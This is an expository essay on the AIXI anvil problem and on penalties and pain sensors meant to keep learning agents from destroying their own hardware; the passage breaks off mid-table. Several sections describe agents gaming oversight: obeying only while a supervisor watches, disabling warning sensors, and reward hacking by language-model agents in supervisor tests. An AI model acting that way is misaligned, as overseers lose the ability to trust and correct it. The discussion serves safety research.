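# The anvil problem and pain-like penalties for agents that do not model their own hardware

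## Why AIXI cannot foresee damage to its own hardware

The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed around 2000. AIXI chooses its actions by predicting their consequences, and its predictions can draw on any process a computer could simulate. But the definition places the agent outside the world it acts on. A falling anvil could crush the processor of a real machine based on AIXI, yet none of the machine's hypotheses would include the anvil stopping the machine's calculations. Critics conclude that such a machine might destroy itself while experimenting.

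One proposed remedy is to give the agent something like the pain animals feel when they are damaged. A trainer can punish the agent when it goes near danger, or engineers can connect a damage sensor to the reward that the agent maximises. Both methods use damage penalties, which are reductions in reward triggered by damage or by approaching danger. Such a penalty might protect the hardware without giving the agent a more accurate model of it. The explanation lies in how AIXI makes decisions.

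### Rewards, percepts and the formula

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step the agent sends out an action, and its environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions are good. It must repeatedly choose between an action that has brought high rewards before and an untried one that may bring higher rewards. If the agent knows the probabilities with which its environment responds to each action, sequential decision theory provides a standard solution. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) starts from this case. Hutter designed AIXI for the case where the agent knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program could generate it.

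Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, write AIXI's choice of action at step *k* like this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum selects the programs that, when *U* feeds them the agent's actions *a*, print exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. This excludes any program that would have printed something other than what the agent has already seen. Each remaining program has weight 2 to the power of minus ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so each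 extra bit halves the weight and short programs dominate. Together the programs make up AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it gives any probability.

The square brackets contain the rewards from the present step *k* to step *m*, the last one the agent counts. The number of steps it counts is its horizon. The alternating sums and maxima represent planning. For each future step, the agent averages over the percepts that might arrive and assumes that it will then pick the best action available. It outputs the first action of the best plan, receives a percept, and repeats the calculation.

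Suppose, as a simplified example, that only two programs still fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and the other 12 (in reality, infinitely many would fit). The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one step left and can either wait or pull a lever. Waiting earns 1 under either program. Pulling the lever earns 0 if the shorter program is right and 4 if the longer one is. The expected reward for pulling it is therefore 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the agent waits.

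With two steps left, it pulls the lever instead. Waiting twice earns 2. If the shorter program is correct, pulling the lever first earns 0, and the agent learns from this and waits on the next step to collect 1. If the longer program is correct, it earns 4 and then another 4. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, which is more than 2. AIXI runs experiments when what it would learn raises the reward it expects later, and it has no separate drive to explore.

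Now add an anvil. The lever releases it, and it crushes the agent's computer just after the first reward arrives. Pulling the lever is then worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 2, so the agent has made a bad choice. It had no means of making a better one, because both programs supply a percept for the second step whatever happened in the first. As the wiki entry *Anvil Problem* puts the general point, AIXI's definition assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best action up to its horizon, even where events have predictably destroyed the machine that does the choosing. (A later version of the definition does leave some probability for the percepts to stop.)

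AIXI treats its action as a free input to each program and ranks actions by what follows from them. It can therefore look like an instance of causal decision theory, the view that one should choose an action by the effects it would cause.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter presented the model to an internet mailing list in April 2002. In *Re: decision theory papers*, Wei Dai (2002) summarized it as two computers that communicate with each other, one representing an intelligent being and the other its environment. The being sends decisions, and the environment sends back information and rewards. Nothing else passes between them, and nothing that happens inside the environment's computer can change how the being's computer works.

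An agent of this kind is usually called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, though Demski and Garrabrant prefer "dualistic". Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Their other example, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can't hold a complete model of her world because she is smaller than it, and there is no sharp boundary between her and the rest of it. Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is any robot.

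AIXI resembles Alexei however we draw the diagram, because its hypothesis class includes no environment that contains AIXI. Every program in the class is computable, but AIXI is not, since no computer could finish the sum over all programs. An environment that contained AIXI would therefore be uncomputable too. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis outside the class.

Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which searches only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* units of time per step. AIXItl is still outside its own hypothesis class, because it is longer than *l* bits. Its computing time per step grows as *t* × 2^*l*, so a search over programs of up to 1,000 bits takes more than 10^300 operations.

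### The anvil

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents AIXI as a sound and complete mathematical model of a superintelligent agent, an ideal that practical designs might approximate rather than something to build directly. The anvil problem matters for those designs because if AIXI has a fault unrelated to computing power, better approximations of it will have the fault too.

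The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AIXI and AIXItl would both sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads" to find out what it does, since neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. For the same reason, he added, AIXI could not comprehend drugs, let alone suicide. He was replying to someone who had written that AIXItl would give us a working AI if it had enough computing time. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces the remark to a comment of 15 March 2008 on the essay *Qualitatively Confused*, which was then on the blog Overcoming Bias and is now on LessWrong. The name "anvil problem" was in print by 2012, when Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox used it in a book chapter and explained it as AIXI not caring that an anvil was about to fall on its head.

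Yudkowsky made a second complaint in the same comment, which is easy to confuse with the first. He wrote that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent gets a chance to win back whatever it loses. One reader asked whether this meant that AIXI could not learn Sokoban, a puzzle in which a crate pushed into a corner stays there for good. Only the theorems that guarantee good performance need this assumption. AIXI can still be run in a world with irreversible mistakes, but without those guarantees. This is a general difficulty with learning by trial and error, which applies to crates as much as to anvils and has no special connection with the agent's view of itself.

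The formula establishes that AIXI leaves out the main harm when it evaluates an action that would wreck its computer, but not that AIXI will take such an action. In the toy case, the agent's choice depends on the length of the longer program. If that program is 14 bits long, its probability falls to 1 in 17. Pulling the lever is then worth about 1.4 over two steps, against 2 for waiting, so the agent doesn't pull it. The anvil stays where it is, though the agent's reason has nothing to do with the anvil. By one commenter's account, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because humans also get by with a dualistic outlook. Nobody seems to have proved either that AIXI would destroy itself or that it wouldn't.

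### Why it expects to go on acting

One might still hope that a powerful enough learner would discover its own dependence on the machine. It could study its circuit boards, read its own specifications and learn the physics of falling iron. Dai has given the clearest account of why this may not help, in a LessWrong discussion with another contributor, Tim Freeman. (Dai is also the originator of updateless decision theory, an alternative to the causal kind, and the discussion grew out of a comparison between the two.)

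Suppose a short program P computes a universe containing a robot whose processor runs AIXI. The robot's decisions reach its motors through output ports, and images and rewards come in through input ports. Each of AIXI's hypotheses has to be an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and prints the agent's percepts. P takes no input, so turning it into an environment requires two extra pieces of code. One finds the output ports in the simulated universe and writes the agent's action there, overriding whatever the physics would have produced. The other reads what arrives at the input ports and prints it as the next percept. Dai calls the result E and says it is presumably the simplest environment that fits everything the agent has seen.

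Suppose the agent considers smashing its processor. E contains a processor, since P simulates all the matter in the robot, but that processor plays no part in producing the agent's actions. The motors in E turn because the extra code writes to the ports, and the code will keep writing after the processor is destroyed. As long as the ports survive, E predicts that the arm will still respond to commands and the camera will still send images. If the robot's arm and camera were upstairs and its computer were in the basement, AIXI would have good reason to keep anvils away from the arm and camera, whose loss would show up in its percepts, but no such reason to protect the computer. If the anvil destroys the ports as well as the processor, E's prediction depends on how the extra code interprets the wreckage, which Dai's argument leaves open.

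Freeman thought the argument made an unreasonable assumption. He pointed out that any machine that runs AIXI would be complicated. If P were too simple to contain one, the agent would be right to infer that something outside the world was inserting the agent's behaviour into it. In a universe that does contain the machine, the evidence would favour the opposite conclusion. An agent that had seen enough of similar machines, of physics and of its own insides would find that its outputs follow from the physics. Code that overrides the physics at one spot would then be unnecessary, and a learner that favours short programs should come to prefer a program without it. Such an agent would expect its outputs to have no further effect on the world once it had destroyed itself.

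The reply is plausible as an account of how a scientist would reason. Dai's rejoinder is that it doesn't matter for AIXI's decisions. A program that works out the agent's outputs from physics, and has no code for taking them in, prints the same percepts whichever action the agent feeds it. Write F for this program, and write *w* for the weight of each program and *V* for the total reward it predicts. If E and F are the two candidates, the value of a plan π is

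$$w_E\,V_E(\pi) + w_F\,V_F$$

and the second term is the same for every plan. It raises all the scores equally and so can't affect which one is highest. F might be a million times as probable as E, and AIXI would still act exactly as if E were certain. The most accurate description of the robot's situation has no influence on what the robot does.

This rejoinder is correct for the formula as Hutter wrote it, but it doesn't quite settle the question, because Freeman also raised the possibility of a mixed program, which predicts some of the agent's behaviour from the hardware and takes only the rest as input. A similar program would insert the agent's actions into its simulation only while the simulated processor is intact. This program does distinguish between actions, and it gets the practical consequence of the anvil roughly right, since it predicts that nothing the agent outputs afterwards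 makes any difference. AIXI's hypothesis class contains this program, but it starts with less weight than E because it is longer. If the clause about the processor takes 20 extra bits, the program starts with about a millionth of E's weight. Both programs predict the same percepts until something breaks the processor, so ordinary observation never changes the ratio, and only damage that the agent survives could change it.

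The exchange between the two men petered out, with Freeman calling the back-and-forth useless and suggesting that he write some experiments in Python instead.

### Two ways to be wrong about an anvil

An agent may drop an anvil on itself out of ordinary ignorance, because it doesn't know that anvils do harm. One of several anonymous AIXI researchers who commented on the problem observed that any learner, including a human, can make this mistake, and that avoiding it has nothing to do with knowing one's own algorithm. A toddler learns to keep away from the stove without knowing anything about neurons. Experience, instruction or punishment can correct this kind of ignorance.

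An agent may also be unable to represent the harm itself, which is that the thing now doing its calculating would stop. AIXI's design guarantees this second failure. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between the agent's thinking and the programs it considers, through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass. The essay *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* concludes that agents of this type cannot identify the computer running their code with "me", but could still learn to defend themselves in certain circumstances. These claims are consistent because the agent would learn a rule connecting events in the world with later percepts, and such a rule can keep a computer safe without containing the idea that the computer is the agent.

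A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* suggested a case that shows how far such rules might go. A single AIXI agent runs on several machines in different places, all sharing data. Whenever something destroys one of the machines, the agent finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. After losing two or three machines, it could well predict that losing the rest would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. If blank percepts bring no reward, it would then guard the machines. This behaviour would be sensible, but it would rest on the false belief that the agent would go on receiving blank percepts after all the machines were destroyed.

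Conversely, an embedded agent might have an excellent model of its own circuits but never have learned that anvils are heavy. Self-destruction is also not always a mistake. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussions imagined a general intelligence built only to win at chess. It realises that its general abilities waste scarce computing power, so it rewrites itself as a plain chess program to win more games, knowing that this will end its existence as a thinker.

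Damage penalties work on the ignorance. They put a bad number into the percept stream, and bad numbers in the percept stream are just what AIXI can learn to predict and avoid. Whether they do anything for the false belief is much less clear, and a robot that steers round an anvil looks the same from outside in either case. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. Does the agent avoid the dangers that its training covered? A penalty that fails here is of no use at all.
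2. Does it avoid dangers that are new, or that it meets when no one is supervising? The first anvil to hit the processor is also the last, so the agent can't learn about that one by experience.
3. Does it leave the warning signal intact? The agent maximises reward, and a broken sensor may cost it less than a careful life.
4. Are its beliefs about its hardware true? An agent could do well on the first three and still expect its arm to go on moving after the computer in the basement is scrap.

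## A trainer who punishes the agent near danger

The most direct way to apply a damage penalty is to have a person watch the agent and lower its reward whenever it nears harm. Rob Bensinger examined this proposal in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between two characters, Rob and Xia, posted on LessWrong on 18 March 2014. Rob presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. Xia defends AIXI, but warns readers that Xia is fictional and may not share the views of Hutter or any other AIXI researcher. Because Bensinger wrote both parts, Xia sometimes concedes points that a real defender might have contested. One reader complained about this in a comment and supplied several of the missing replies.

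### The punishment button

Xia starts from Hutter's suggestion that a human could watch AIXI's decisions and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. The trainer could also have a punishment button, which takes a little off the agent's reward when it starts to lift the anvil above its head. When the agent plays near a volcano, the trainer rewards each move away from the rim. The agent would then avoid anvils and volcanoes, and in Xia's view it wouldn't need to understand that they could damage or kill it. Engineers would get an agent that behaves as if it knows it can die, without waiting for a theoretical breakthrough.

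The proposal needs no change to AIXI's formula, because the trainer and the button are parts of the environment. After a few punishments, AIXI predicts a lower reward whenever the anvil goes up, so plans that involve lifting anvils score badly.

*Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* contains a similar scheme and adds a robot that repairs the agent after mild damage. The trainer rewards the agent for leaving the robot intact, building copies of it or improving it. In time the agent might behave as if it valued its own repair. The essay presents this only as a possibility, and one that might require a trainer of "unfeasibly large intelligence".

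A reader of that essay described in one line what such training does. Write *P* for the agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, and *s*₀ for everything it experiences during training. After training, the agent behaves like a new agent with the prior

$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$$

where *s*₀*s* means the training history followed by some later history *s*. On this view, a trainer with a punishment button is editing the prior by a roundabout route, and the reader thought that designers should instead work out which prior they want and write it in. That is good advice if they know how to write it. The button's attraction is that a trainer can recognise a robot about to hurt itself without being able to define "hurt" in code. But the formula also shows a limit, since training can't add a program that AIXI's hypothesis class leaves out.

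### Dangers that give no warning

Rob first objects that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. If the agent's job is to cure cancer, the trainer can punish it for going anywhere near a cliff without hindering its work. If its job is to rescue mountain climbers, it has to work at the edge, where a safe movement and a fatal one may differ by a few centimetres. Punishing it for being close would stop it from doing the job, and the trainer can't punish it after a fatal movement.

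Xia proposes training the agent for a long period in a controlled setting, where its hardware suffers small, survivable damage. Rob replies that this fails for any damage that makes the agent forget it was damaged, and Xia answers that the trainer should instead punish the agent for getting close to such damage. This raises the rescue robot problem again, because a rescue robot has to go near danger to do its job.

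The commenter who disliked the dialogue form had a better reply, that every agent has this problem. A human climber who dies in a fall learns nothing from it either. Another reader, Cyan, commented on *The Problem with AIXI* that Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed long ago without their parents' precautions and constant supervision. Bensinger agreed that the right kind of self-model may not be enough for safety, since an agent also needs plenty of representative experience. Yudkowsky's complaint about losses that can't be won back also applies to any learner.

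### Learning what the trainer fears

Rob then argues that punishment makes the agent depend on its programmers' ability to foresee threats. Xia is incredulous, because Solomonoff induction, AIXI's way of weighting programs, is best at generalising from examples. If a trainer shows AIXI eight deadly things and punishes it more as each one approaches, it should predict the punishment for a ninth very well.

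The commenter strengthened this reply with an argument about program length. Suppose the trainer has punished the agent for approaching fire, lava, acid and sharks. The rule "don't damage your body" fits those punishments, and so does a list of the four dangers that leaves out anvils. The list is longer, so AIXI gives it less weight. If the general rule takes 30 bits and the list takes 50, the general rule starts out about a million times as probable. A critic who expects the agent to avoid lava but still drop the anvil has to explain why it would favour the longer rule, which Rob never does.

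Recent experiments with language models give the reply some support. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had models plan their way through small grid puzzles, then told them only which steps had been dangerous, one bit per step. After each round of attempts, the model wrote rules for itself and tried again. It usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 attempts. In a puzzle where pushing a box into a corner does permanent harm, one model worked out that entering the box's cell was dangerous specifically from the north. But unlike AIXI, these models had already been trained on a great deal of text about the world. The warnings also came from the puzzle's own hidden scoring, so every dangerous step was flagged.

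Rob worries about the dangers the trainer misses. He says the agent learns to predict what the programmers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If a threat is exotic enough, AIXI might correctly predict that the programmers won't notice it. It would then expect no punishment and have no reason to keep away.

The list of dangers was only a weak competitor to the rule "reward falls when my body is about to suffer damage", but the trainer introduces a strong one, "reward falls when the trainer presses the button". The button rule is true, and it may need few extra bits, because a program that predicts the agent's camera images already has to simulate the trainer, including the trainer's hands. Every mistake by the trainer is also evidence for it. If the trainer once punishes the agent for picking up a foam anvil, the damage rule predicts the wrong reward, and only longer versions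 with an exception for foam still fit the data.

A reader of *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* made the same point about that essay's scheme. The agent could learn that a human sensing danger is bad, which would predict its rewards better than the danger itself does. It might then remove the human's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. The essay's author called this a "very valid point."

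How much this matters depends on how good the trainer is. For fire, lava and anvils, the two rules lead to the same behavior. The commenter also pointed out that children learn from their parents what the parents think is deadly, and that parents are not perfect programmers. An agent with a well-informed trainer would learn useful fears and be exposed only to dangers the trainer didn't know about.

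Another difficulty with the rule "don't damage your body" is that it's unclear what AIXI would count as its body. Cole Wyeth, who has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, wrote in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* that Hutter thinks the agent will see its own hand on camera and build a model of its hardware from such observations. Wyeth added, "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those action bits", which is the processor. A rule learned from damage to arms and lenses might extend to a processor bolted to the same frame, but if the processor is in a basement, the trainer would have to teach the agent about it separately.

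### A reward at the bottom of the cliff

An agent that predicts every punishment correctly may still decide that a danger is worth the punishment. Rob's example is an agent that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff. The trainer has taught it to expect small, brief punishments, but not to fear a reward of zero forever. Given its beliefs, it is sensible for the agent to jump to find out whether the reward is there.

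A simple calculation gives the size of penalty needed to stop it. Suppose that staying on the clifftop pays 0.5 a step and that the agent's horizon *H* is 1,000 steps, so staying is worth 500. The agent gives probability *p* to the idea that the fall leads to a place that pays 1 a step. Otherwise it expects to go on receiving 0.5, because none of the programs it takes seriously has its percepts stopping. If it also expects a penalty *D* for jumping, then jumping is worth

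$$p \cdot 1000 + (1-p) \cdot 500 - D = 500 + 500p - D$$

The agent stays only if this is less than 500, so *D* must exceed 500*p*, or 0.5*pH* in general. With no penalty, the agent jumps whenever *p* is above zero.

The trainer must also set a larger penalty when punishment is uncertain. If the agent has learned that punishment follows only one approach in ten, a penalty of *D* lowers its expected reward by *D*/10, so the trainer must multiply *D* by ten to get the same effect.

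| Probability *p* of the better place | Penalty needed if it always arrives | Penalty needed if it arrives one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | more than 5 | more than 50 |
| 0.1 | more than 50 | more than 500 |
| 0.5 | more than 250 | more than 2,500 |

The true loss is 500 in every row, because the fall wrecks the computer and the agent collects nothing more. AIXI never counts this loss. An agent that did count it, and that also saw a 1% chance of surviving in the better place, would value the jump at 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and staying at 500. It would stay by a margin of 490 without any penalty. AIXI with a penalty of 6 also stays, but by a margin of 1. If a new observation raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.02, AIXI jumps, while the other agent still stays by a margin of 480.

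The commenter asked where the idea of gold in a lava pit comes from, and why it should outweigh every other model of the world. This is a fair challenge, because the calculation leaves out the pessimistic hypotheses. Suppose the agent also gives probability *q* to there being no reward at the bottom of the cliff. The penalty then only has to exceed 0.5(*p* − *q*)*H*. If the good and bad surprises are equally likely, they cancel out and even the smallest penalty is enough. If the agent has met rising punishment on every approach to the edge, it has some reason to think the bad surprise is likelier. Rob has an answer, though he doesn't spell it out. An agent that expects to go on acting after the fall may also expect to be able to climb back up. It would then lose only a few steps of reward if the surprise were bad, but would collect the extra reward until the horizon if it were good, which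 again favors jumping.

Theory doesn't determine *p* and *q*, because AIXI's prior depends on which universal machine runs its hypotheses. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) argues that some choices make AIXI malfunction seriously, and that it keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely because it doesn't explore enough. An agent that explores too little might never go near the cliff. But the remedies the paper mentions, such as an added drive to explore or deliberate optimism about untried actions, would make the jump more tempting.

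### How large a penalty, and how to deliver it

A trainer who doesn't know *p* has to prepare for the worst case. In the example, a penalty above 500 would be enough even if the agent were certain of the better place. If life on the clifftop gave almost no reward, the required penalty would rise to 1,000. This is presumably why Rob estimates that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as the maximum reward the agent could collect before its horizon.

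Xia is happy with a penalty of that size, but Rob warns that fear of it might dominate everything the agent does. With a penalty of 1,000, even a 1% chance of punishment lowers the agent's expected reward by 10, as much as it earns in 20 ordinary steps. A rescue robot trained this way might leave the climber on the ledge.

The trainer also has to deliver the penalty through the reward channel. If that channel carries only numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that would have earned 0.5 on each step can lose at most 0.5 per step, so a penalty of 250 requires 500 steps of zero reward. The trainer can't impose those steps after the fall, because the machine no longer works. Xia therefore suggests punishments that climb steeply as the agent nears the edge.

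Suppose the channel allows larger negative numbers, and the trainer subtracts 1 from the agent's reward at eight metres from the edge, 2 at seven metres, 4 at six, and so on up to 128 at one metre. These penalties add up to 255, which is just enough to deter the agent at *p* = 0.5. The agent could also extend the pattern and expect a penalty of 256 at the edge and more beyond it. Rob objects that the trainers would then be relying on fooling AIXI, which is supposed to be superb at predicting sequences, into predicting a punishment that will never come. He is right about the punishment beyond the edge, but not about the 255, because the agent really would receive those penalties on the way if the trainer was there to give them.

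### Why the penalty needs an upper limit

Xia first proposed punishments that grow without limit as the agent nears the edge, so that it would expect an infinite punishment for falling. Rob objects that this would make the agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. In the story behind the name, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to repay him with a huge benefit. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always name a benefit large enough to outweigh his doubts.

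AIXI would be open to the same trick because of the way it weights programs. Adding twenty bits to a program divides its weight by about a million, but those bits may be enough to change a penalty of 100 into one of 10^100, and a millionth of 10^100 is still 10^94. The size of the threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. Some program of this kind exists for every action, including standing still, so the agent would always be avoiding whichever imaginary catastrophe had the shortest description. If infinite penalties were possible, any plan with the slightest chance of one would have a value of minus infinity, and the agent couldn't rank walking along the cliff path above jumping off the cliff.

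Xia now proposes a very large but bounded punishment instead of an infinite one. This deals with the mugging. If the total penalty is capped at 1,000, a one-in-a-million threat can change a plan's value by at most 0.001. The cap only has to be high enough to deter the agent from real cliffs.

### When nobody is watching

Rob's last objection is the hardest for Xia to answer. AIXI will notice that the trainer's hands move towards the button just before each punishment, and will correctly suspect that it won't be punished when the hands are gone. A good learner would test this when it got the chance, and would find that it could walk to the edge without being punished.

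If a penalty arrives only one time in ten, making it ten times as large can compensate, but only if the agent can't tell which time it will arrive. An agent that can see the trainer is gone expects no penalty, so increasing the penalty won't deter it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for reinforcement learners, includes a version of this problem. The agent has to reach a goal by a long path or by a short cut across a marked tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see when. If the supervisor is present, the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile; otherwise it loses nothing. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time. According to Gallego, the long path scores 41, and the short cut scores 47 unpunished or 17 punished. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore take the long path under supervision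 and the short cut otherwise, for an average of 44.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests randomised inspection as one remedy, so that the agent always has reason to behave as if someone were watching. The short cut saves 6 points and the penalty is 30, so an agent that couldn't detect an inspection would take the long path whenever the chance of one was above 1 in 5. Ticket inspections on trains work the same way. But the inspections have to be undetectable, and AIXI considers every computable pattern in what it sees and hears, so they would be harder to hide from AIXI than from a train passenger.

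*Parenting* (2019) describes another approach, in which an agent learns from human guidance and receives no signal when nobody is looking. The agent had 50 chances to query a human while the supervisor was present. When the supervisor was absent, its policy was still correct in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other 4 it ran into a wall. It had not learned to act differently when unsupervised, because the training attached no signal to the supervisor's leaving. AIXI's trainer can't use this method without changing the agent, because AIXI receives a reward at every step. If AIXI takes a step near the edge and isn't punished, it receives an ordinary reward and learns from it.

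Language models do badly on the supervisor test for a different reason. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of the test without describing the rewards or the purpose of the task. All four preferred the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged about 28 points on the score it could observe and about 13 on a hidden score that always counts the penalty. On Gallego's figures, an agent that always took the short cut would average 32 observed and 17 hidden, and one that took it only when unsupervised would average 44 observed and 29 hidden. So GPT-5-mini hadn't learned to avoid the penalty at all, whereas Rob's cunning agent obeys while the trainer watches. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the rewards of several such tests, the observed scores went up but the hidden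 ones didn't improve.

Gallego's models did better on the same test, but their warnings marked the steps where the hidden score fell below the visible one. In this test, that happens only when the supervisor is away, so the warnings in effect replaced the absent supervisor. The result was also fragile. When at least a fifth of the harmless steps drew false warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's hidden score fell from 41 to 17, the score for taking the short cut.

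A reader called Peterdjones thought that Bensinger was asking for too much. Peterdjones argued that the risk from an AI that might wipe out humanity should be as close to zero as possible, but that an AIXI foolish enough to destroy itself only wastes money. Its owners could weigh the cost of training against the cost of lost machines and accept some rate of loss, as people do with their own risks. Bensinger replied on *The Problem with AIXI* that it would also waste researchers' time, and that the cause of a mistake matters as well as its frequency, because experience that corrects ignorance may never correct a faulty prior.

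Peterdjones has the better argument for a robot in a laboratory, where someone is always at the button and a spare processor is available. The argument weakens as the robot does more on its own. Bensinger compared supervising such an agent to caring for a young child, but parents can gradually stop watching because the child comes to understand what a fall would do. AIXI's trainer would have to stay at the button permanently or set up a device that is always there to press it.

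## Damage sensors wired to the reward

A sensor on the robot's body could take the trainer's place at the button. Engineers fit the robot with gauges for pressure, heat or strain, and a circuit lowers the agent's reward whenever a gauge registers something harmful. If *r* is the reward for the task and *d* is the gauge's reading, the agent receives

$$r' = r - c\,d$$

where *c* is the price the engineers put on one unit of damage. As with the trainer's button, AIXI's formula stays as it was. The agent can't wait for a sensor to leave the room, as it could with a trainer. Nor does a foam anvil cause a penalty just because it looks alarming. On the other hand, a pressure gauge doesn't register a real anvil until the anvil touches it, whereas a trainer can punish the agent for standing underneath one.

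### What counts as the body

Wyeth and a commenter discussed this proposal on LessWrong, under Wyeth's post about how AIXI should behave after actions it wouldn't have chosen. The post cited Hutter's argument that humans get by with a dualistic outlook. The commenter replied that humans also feel pain when they damage their bodies, and asked what AIXI has instead. Wyeth answered that it would be standard to lower the reward when AIXI is at risk of harming its body.

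The commenter then objected that it could be hard to define "its body" for AIXI. To pick out one robot among all the worlds AIXI considers, the programmers would have to describe much of our universe in advance, which AIXI was supposed to work out for itself.

Wyeth answered that anyone who builds AIXI has to specify where its reward comes from anyway. If it has a robot body, the engineers can have sensors on that body supply pain signals without defining "body" for the agent. The commenter accepted this. AIXI could receive the signals long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved.

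Wyeth is right that AIXI doesn't need the concept of a body, only a regularity to learn, such as reward falling when something hits the arm. But the engineer then decides what counts as the body by choosing where to put the sensors. If the arm has sensors and the computer in the basement has none, the agent learns to protect the arm. If the engineer fixed a sensor to a vase, the agent would learn to protect the vase in the same way. AIXI learns what a signal means only in the sense that it learns which events come before it. It can do this perfectly without learning that one of the sensors is attached to the machine that computes its decisions.

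A sensor on that machine also has to respond to something milder than destruction, or the agent will never receive the signal. Suppose the casing registers knocks, and the agent has lost 1, 2 and 5 units of reward when weights of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms were dropped on it. AIXI would then expect to lose 50 units if a 50-kilogram anvil were dropped, and may well leave the anvil alone for that reason. It would never receive that penalty, because the anvil would destroy the machine first, just as it would never receive the trainer's punishment beyond the cliff edge.

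Wyeth claimed that pain signals would at least improve AIXI's chances early in life. But Wyeth also acknowledged that the prevailing view that AIXI wouldn't protect its brain "may well be correct", and that a powerful enough agent might plan around the signals.

### Many sensors, one reward

During the discussion between Dai and Freeman, a contributor pointed out that animals have millions of pain sensors working in parallel, while AIXI receives its reward as a single number. The contributor thought this gave animals an advantage, because their sensors encode prior knowledge about the common causes of pain, so an animal doesn't have to experiment to find out what hurts.

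Someone objected that the difference was bogus, because sixteen 64-bit numbers fit inside one 1,024-bit number. The first contributor replied that combining the numbers this way doesn't work if the agent adds its rewards together and maximises the total, as AIXI does. The objector conceded the point and added that in AIXI's case the code that combines the signals has to be part of the environment.

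Suppose a robot has one damage sensor on its foot and one on its hand, each reading from 0 to 9, and the engineers write both readings as a single two-digit penalty. A 3 at the foot and a 7 at the hand make 37. An agent that minimises the total penalty treats one unit of damage to the foot as equal to ten units to the hand. It would accept nine extra units at the hand to save one at the foot, though the engineers did not intend this trade-off. Both readings can be recovered from each penalty, but the agent compares plans only by the total.

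Summing the sensor readings into the reward loses two things, and one of them, the location of the damage, is easy to restore. An agent that sees only its reward fall from 1 to −4 can't tell whether the damage is to the foot, the hand or the processor casing, and experimenting to find out could bring more penalties. The engineers can give it the location by also sending each reading through the observation channel, which AIXI already has.

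The other loss is harder to repair. Once damage and task reward are part of the same total, enough task reward can outweigh any damage. If a task gives a reward of 6 and the damage carries a penalty of 5, AIXI does the task, whether the damage is to a replaceable fingertip or to the only processor. The engineers can use their own knowledge of what is harmful to set a larger penalty for processor damage, but AIXI will still accept that damage if the task reward is large enough.

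*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward that is a list of numbers, one for each objective, instead of a single sum. With such a reward, a designer could rule out every plan that exceeds a damage limit, then compare the rest by task reward. AIXI as Hutter defined it can't do this, because its formula scores each plan with a single number and picks the plan with the highest score.

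### Robots with artificial pain

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written more than a century ago, the robots feel almost no bodily pain and fail to protect themselves, so Dr. Gall makes them sensitive to it. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) recall the play in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, but they note that engineers build the detection of potentially damaging contact, not the experience of pain.

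*An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) describes an early working example, a robot arm. "Pain is a system that protects us," Kuehn told the journalist Evan Ackerman in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*. The design uses a simulated skin 2 centimetres thick, with about ten artificial nerve cells per cubic centimetre. The deeper an object presses, the more cells fire. Other signals represent the speed of the contact, the stress on the skin and how often the contact repeats.

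The controller then sorts each contact into one of four classes:

| Class | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| No pain | Continues its task and compensates for the push |
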